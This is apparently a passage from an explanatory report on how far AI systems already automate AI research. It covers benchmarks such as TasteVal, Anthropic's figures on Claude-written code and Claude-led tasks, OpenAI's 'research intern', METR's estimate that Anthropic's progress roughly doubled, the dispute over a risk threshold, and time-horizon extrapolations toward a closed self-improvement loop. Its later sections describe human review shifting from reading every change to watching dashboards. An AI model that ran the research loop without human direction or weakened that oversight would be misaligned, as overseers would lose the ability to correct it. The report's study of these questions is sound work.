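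OpenAI's self-improvement index combines several kinds of technical work into one score, including troubleshooting research systems, speeding up programs for graphics chips, improving training recipes, running machine learning experiments and helping to improve another model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Huxiu points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score is therefore not the share of tasks the model passed, and it doesn't mean the model is 58% of the way to improving itself. Outsiders also can't tell whether the 16-point rise came from one kind of task or from all of them.

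### Designing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a larger share of the work. The agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day need to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

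The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing.

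The agents' result is impressive, but they worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, who put in about 80 hours over a normal working week. Anthropic's staff also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which made progress easy to measure. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A system that ran the loop alone would have to find out whether a promising small-scale result holds at full scale, and a wrong guess could waste an expensive training run.

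*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most careful test of experiment design, separates that skill from coding. The model under test acted as a "Researcher" that described experiments in words. A "Coder" agent, which always ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran each experiment on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip), and reported the results. The Researcher then chose the next experiment, and the process repeated until the Researcher had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

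TasteVal's eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that the tasks do not end up in training data. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

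The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much chip time each side needs to reach the same score:

$$M = \frac{\text{chip time the expert needed}}{\text{chip time the model needed}}$$

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Opus 5.5 runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Results varied greatly between tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is slightly better than the best human attempts.

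Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether Opus 4.8 designs worse experiments when it can't write or see the code. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it designed the experiments and wrote the code itself, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so the separation made no clear difference.

The compute multiplier depends more on speed than on the quality of the final result, so Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of the chip time used. The leading models' multiplier has grown much faster since December 2025 than before, but their final scores show no such acceleration, so the recent jump is mostly in how efficiently models reach a good result.

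Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. Training the same model twice with different random starting points gives slightly different scores. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any later improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different starting point. A loop that skips this check will build on results that were due to chance. Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea halfway, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

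A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the smallest error that random variation allows.

### Choosing what to work on

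In TasteVal, people supply the problem and a score that measures progress on it. Frontier research often has neither. To test the effect of a missing score, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four tasks so that the Researcher was no longer given scores or told exactly how its work would be marked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The model usually built its own tests, often using public data as a guess at what the hidden data would look like. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had done the original version with scores.

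Anthropic has tested a small part of research judgment, choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5 in 51% of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64%.

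These moments favour the models because Anthropic selected them for the researchers' poor choices. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview and a share $w$ of all moments are detours, the judge would prefer the model overall when

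$$0.64w + 0.20(1 - w) > 0.5$$

This requires $w$ to be above about 68%. Unless researchers choose wrongly more than two thirds of the time, replacing all their choices with the model's would usually lead to worse decisions. The model's second opinion could still be valuable if somebody can tell when to follow it.

The test has other limits. The judge was a Claude model and may have favoured ideas like its own. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. The test also covered only the choice of the next step in an investigation, which is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

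METR's November update included tasks that come closer to that larger decision. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks rely on human opinion to judge quality, so they lack the firm standard of a proof or a working program. But designing useful evaluations is central to AI research, and a loop that can't do it will depend on people to decide what counts as progress.

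Models also rarely change the basic methods of their field. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, a few substantially changed one component, and none contained a component new to the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs contained no inventions either. Huxiu reports that most agents in AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on AI itself, did not modify the core algorithm by which a model learns from its data.

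The TasteVal result is weak evidence that models can't invent, because none of the human experts' solutions counted as inventions either. With one chip and 40 hours, combining known methods is probably sensible. It is also unclear how much invention a closed loop would need. Anthropic argues that ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system without much originality could still improve its successors for some time, but it might get stuck once known methods stopped producing gains.

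### Memory, coordination and computing power

These last capabilities have the least direct evidence, partly because most benchmarks don't test them. METR's tasks don't require knowledge of earlier projects, and TasteVal's tasks don't require agents to coordinate with one another in real time.

Members of a research group remember not only their results but also which approaches failed, why, and whether the reason still applies now that models are larger. Simple notes can help an agent through a series of similar tasks, as the experiments on the cost of self-improvement showed. Knowledge that carries over to different projects is harder to build up. Chen and colleagues use the term "scientific amnesia" for cases where a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but the system accumulates no knowledge of method. Among the papers they surveyed, they found none that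 measured whether a system can keep its methods when it moves on to a different kind of question.

Coordination also becomes harder as projects grow. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small, old model, a task that benchmarks cover well, with running five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project shared findings, but they all worked on one problem with one score. In a company, teams compete for chips, change code that others rely on and sometimes reach conflicting conclusions.

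Adding agents can't fully make up for slow experiments. A hundred agents with enough chips can test a hundred ideas tonight, but an idea that depends on tonight's results has to wait until tomorrow. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. TasteVal measures how well a model uses successive rounds on one chip, so it provides little evidence about how well a model would direct thousands of chips at once.

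Access to computing power differs from the other requirements because people can grant or refuse it. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale systems up. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease, so a system that ran the loop alone would need to use it well. It could do that by choosing better experiments, and perhaps by reasoning for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it needed less chip time to reach the same scores, by a factor of about 1.4, although the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain. This result does not show whether a model could divide a large company's computing power sensibly among competing projects.

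| Capability | Best current evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | A time horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra | Messy tasks that depend on earlier work; human times for long tasks |
| Error recovery | Rising success on long tasks, but people stepped in during over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | A measure of the errors that a system catches without help; a 99% time horizon |
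| Building and running experiments | CORE-Bench saturated; a small training program made about 52 times as fast | Tests on full-scale training systems |
| Experiment design | Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts; agents recovered 97% of the supervision gap | Problems without a clear score; results that hold for production models |
| Research judgment | Mythos Preview's next step preferred in 64% of detours, but models' steps in only about 20% of cases where the researcher chose well | A test of choosing whole projects, judged by how they turn out |
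| Memory across projects | Notes help agents with series of similar tasks | A measure of whether knowledge of method accumulates |
| Coordination of many agents | Parallel agents shared findings on one well-defined problem | Tests with several projects that depend on one another |
| Access to computing power | Agents use small, fixed budgets well | Evidence that a system can allocate a large budget; people's permission to do so |

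## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Laboratory tests score a model on a fixed task, whereas agents in an AI company work on whatever the staff need that day, and some of the results go into the next model. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on this work. Some figures measure how much of the work agents do, others measure how much faster people work with them, and a few measure how much faster the models themselves improve. These figures can differ widely, because agents may write most of a company's code even if that code does little to improve the next model.

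### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of production code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Humans didn't write all the remaining lines, because some come from other automatic tools and the company's records miss some of Claude's.

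The share of lines of code written by Claude doesn't show who had the ideas, because code counts as Claude's whether an engineer planned the program in detail or typed a single sentence.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had stayed constant. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but presumably not worth four years of an engineer's time, or the company would have assigned somebody to make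 them.

Even so, the rise is hard to dismiss. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much writing eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output, of which code is only a part. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

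To assess quality, Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether Claude Code clearly succeeded at a user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the responsible setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. Staff disagree about whether Claude's code is as easy for other engineers to build on as a colleague's, but many think it has roughly caught up since late 2025.

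People still have to check the code, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes first. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site.

Agents have spread well beyond engineering. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company was also producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The increase therefore can't be explained just by the most productive people adopting the tools first, but other changes at the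 fast-growing company during the same months could also have contributed.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's overall AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, at which people only supervise.

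*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the level of automation. Claude worked with people or took the lead in over 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

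The 26% is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how much AI systems contribute to progress. Fixing a chart and choosing the data for a full-sized training run both count as tasks, but the second matters far more to the next model. Written records also capture some kinds of work better than others. A manager's decision to drop a project may leave a single line in Slack, or nothing.

Another weakness is that Claude models both investigated and graded Claude's contribution. A lenient judge would inflate the figure, but it should inflate earlier figures too, and Anthropic puts the share for February 2026 at under 1%. The rise over six months is therefore more convincing than the exact level. Part of the rise may still come from modest improvements on tasks that were already close to the threshold between "collaborates" and "leads".

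### OpenAI's research intern

The Information reported in autumn 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected the company to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. The company uses "research intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

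This is less demanding than the name may suggest. People still choose the task and direct the work, and the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI also both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. However, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human intern for most tasks.

OpenAI's data on how its researchers use agents are more informative than the label. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less time in total than the staff worked. But an hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, since some agents do in minutes what takes a person a day and others spend hours on an approach that fails. The ratio is also not comparable with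 Anthropic's six to one, which covers the whole company but only interactive agents.

Spending has also grown. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users use more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agent rose as well, but also that it had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

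Some of the most concrete evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Troubleshooting is a real part of research, and agents seem to have replaced people's help with it rather than added to that help.

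AI agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI measured by how long a task would take a person. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which probably leaves out much of the vaguer work. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on longer tasks.

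OpenAI also sorted agents' text output by research phase. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision can end a project with thousands of lines of code. But the small share fits OpenAI's account, in which people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

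### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

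One reason for doubt is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Even after doing the work, the developers were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. They thought they had worked $1/0.80 = 1.25$ times as fast but had actually worked $1/1.19 \approx 0.84$ times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they did, since people may be wrong by more or by less when they estimate a larger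 effect.

The error may occur because AI changes how the work feels. Waiting for an agent and reading its output take less effort than typing, so the same hour can seem shorter. People may also remember one task that an agent finished in a minute better than three they had to redo.

The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept tasks they didn't want to do by hand out of the trial. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial was likely to underestimate the benefit.

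Self-reports remained a problem even after that particular result became outdated. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

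### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models improve, as METR tried to do in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held some fifteen interviews with people at Anthropic and studied the company's own figures on staff numbers, AI use, benchmark results and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

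METR's access was unusually deep but had limits. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had never released, but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

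The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

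If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's actual result was 1.9, which means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year.

Unreleased models matter for this estimate because companies use models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. The newer internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that with public models alone, one could make a case that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz adds that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

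The result depends considerably on how one analyses the data.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

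The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which determines whether a rise from 80% to 90% on a test counts for more than a rise from 40% to 50%. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on this assumption, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

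METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the answer matters because an acceleration of 1.4 would be a much less dramatic finding.

The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, because those are the tasks benchmarks contain. The news agency AP (2026) left out this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it isn't clear how far the result applies to more complex work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences among the newest models harder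 to measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but it thinks other non-AI factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff have no agreed view.

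The 80% is easy to misread as the share of research that AI does. It is a share of the *extra* speed. If progress is $A$ times as fast as before and AI explains a share $s$ of the increase, then without AI's contribution it would have been

$$1 + (1 - s)(A - 1)$$

times as fast. With $A = 1.9$ and $s = 0.8$, that is 1.18, so AI made progress about $1.9/1.18 \approx 1.6$ times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With $A = 1.4$, the same calculation gives about 1.3. The full effect of AI is somewhat larger than this, because coding agents were already helping Anthropic's researchers in the last months of the earlier period.

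Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, and said that many of those conclusions matched his own view.

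Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, disclosed that the redactions affected important evidence, and gave a wide range of uncertainty. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's contribution. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. The result was at least unexpected, since according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

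### Twelve times faster at a desk, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how both this figure and the seemingly incompatible estimate that progress is only about twice as fast could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

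The argument starts from the two main sources of better models, which are more computing power for training and better methods for using it. Suppose that better methods add growth at a rate $g_m$ and more computing power adds $g_c$, so that total progress grows at $g_m + g_c$. If the total doubles while computing power grows as before, methods must supply the whole increase. Their new rate is $2g_m + g_c$, which is

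$$2 + \frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

times the old one. If computing power used to contribute half as much as methods, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast. If the two contributed equally, methods must improve three times as fast.

Better methods, in turn, come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and that progress follows

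$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

AI speeds up only the labour, so labour must rise by the square of the gain in methods. Allowing for some doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates a two- to threefold gain in methods, which requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Today's gain in labour should be higher still, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea takes more work. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, and notes that this is close to what the staff report.

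Tenfold here means that each researcher thinks, reads and writes ten times as fast. It isn't the same as giving each researcher nine assistants, because people who work in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another.

The agreement between the two figures depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take only 3.7 times as much labour, rather than 6.3 times. The polls could also be wrong by a large factor, as METR's own trial suggests. Still, a large gain in researchers' speed can produce a much smaller gain in the speed of progress, because an experiment that takes minutes instead of days to write still needs hours on the chips. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now try far more of them,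 which adds to the demand for chips.

### The dispute over a warning threshold

Whether the acceleration has reached a factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses that figure in a threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

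In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less confident in this view than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

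METR also read a private version, and Brinsa compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

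In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed by then.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's own interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The dispute is therefore about what a company should do when its best estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold. Anthropic reported which side it thought the true figure was more likely to be on. METR's reading, under which the threshold counts as crossed whenever crossing it is plausible, is better suited to an early warning, because a warning issued only once the company is certain comes late. But under that reading, noisy data could trigger the warning long before progress had doubled.

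The choice of baseline could also make the estimate too high or too low. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow then, its fastest sustained rate before AI helped was higher than the baseline, and the true multiple is below two. If AI was already contributing noticeably by 2025, the rate without it was lower, and the multiple is above two.

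By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position, telling investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic has already met it.

### Where people remain in the loop

In one sense, the loop from one model to the next is already running, since Claude writes most of the code used to develop later versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research tasks and collaborates with people on most of the rest. The tasks Claude leads correspond to human-on-the-loop work, in which people supervise and approve. None of the work Anthropic measured belongs in the fully closed category.

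METR's interviews support this picture. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon. The doubling in speed, if it is real, therefore happened while people were still choosing the direction of the research. AI can substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, and one of METR's objections to Anthropic's February risk report was that it overlooked this possibility.

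AI agents now produce so much work that people are also changing how they review it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Many instead spend time on what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools to show what the agents are doing and monitoring whole chains of agents. Someone who used to read every change and now watches a dashboard has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Employees are making this change because there is too much to read, and no one has yet established that it is safe.

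## Do current trends point to a closed loop?

By July 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research tasks but did none of them entirely by itself. People who expect it to do this research without human help usually argue from trends. They reason that AI systems keep getting better at the work that makes up AI research, so at some point they should be able to do all of it.

### The argument from trends

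Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. *AI research is made of tasks.* This rests on analyses of the work, such as Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks.
2. *AI systems complete ever longer tasks.* This rests mainly on METR's time horizon, and other measures broadly agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.
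3. *The inputs behind this progress keep growing.* This rests on figures for chip sales and for the efficiency of training methods.
4. *Nobody knows of a required task that is out of reach.* This rests on the absence of a demonstrated barrier, and on a record of skills that AI systems lacked and then acquired. Anthropic's examples include explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles.
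5. *Therefore, the human share of AI research can fall towards zero.*

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it is a claim about what we don't know. Some of the most important tasks, such as choosing whole projects, have no good test, so a barrier there would be hard to notice. The first premise also has a problem. Deciding which tasks to do and how they fit together is itself a task, but it has no clear end or fixed length, so a measure based on task length doesn't work well for it.

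The share of the work done by people can also fall towards zero without reaching it. If people do only 1% of the work, but that 1% includes deciding what the next model should be good at, the loop still depends on them. Current trends therefore support a fairly confident prediction that people will do much less of the research, but a much less confident one that they will do none.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

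If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, getting from a horizon of $h_0$ to a horizon of $h$ takes

$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)$$

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were using in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A person works about 160 hours in a month, so a one-month horizon would be ten times as long as 16 hours, or about 3.3 doublings. Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months earlier.

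| Target | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, 50% reliability | 3.3 | 13 months (April 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| A year's work, 50% reliability | 6.9 | 28 months (July 2028) | 48 months (March 2030) |
| A month's work, 99% reliability | 9.4 | 38 months (May 2029) | 66 months (September 2031) |
| A year's work, 99% reliability | 13.0 | 52 months (July 2030) | 91 months (October 2033) |

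The same trend gives dates more than six years apart, and the choice of target affects the date at least as much as the choice of pace. The newest measurement changes little. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A month's work, about 160 hours, is two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in November 2026. The horizon would reach it in mid-2027 at that pace, or in January 2028 at seven months per doubling.

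The 99% rows are the least certain. They assume that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, which puts the 99% horizon at 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Real results don't fit this assumption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%, where the assumption would give about four and a half hours. Fitting METR's curve to Todd's two figures puts the 99% horizon at about 1/6,300 of the 50% horizon. That would add more than six doublings and move the month-long target to 2031 at the faster pace and 2035 at the slower one.

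But 1/6,300 of 14 hours is eight seconds, which is hard to believe for a model that reliably does much longer routine jobs. A few faulty tasks could produce this result, so neither calculation deserves much trust. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the high-reliability horizon to do the same, but that doesn't show how much shorter it is to begin with. A system also may not need 99% reliability on the first attempt if it can recognise a failure and start again.

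The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, even though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift every date in the table by only five to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one source of bias in the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the real growth would be faster than measured.

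Another distortion makes past growth look more impressive than it was. Anthropic's models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, about seven and a half doublings. Nearly three of those doublings were easier to achieve than the later ones, because they fell between four and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI.

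The doubling time may not stay constant, either. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Todd reports that many people expect it to keep shrinking, since a system that can plan and correct errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's essay disagrees, arguing that learning to deliver a feature in a few weeks does not make a junior developer able to guide a project of a million lines of code. The comparison is a good one, because the longer job involves different decisions as well as more of the same ones.

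### Chips, methods and data

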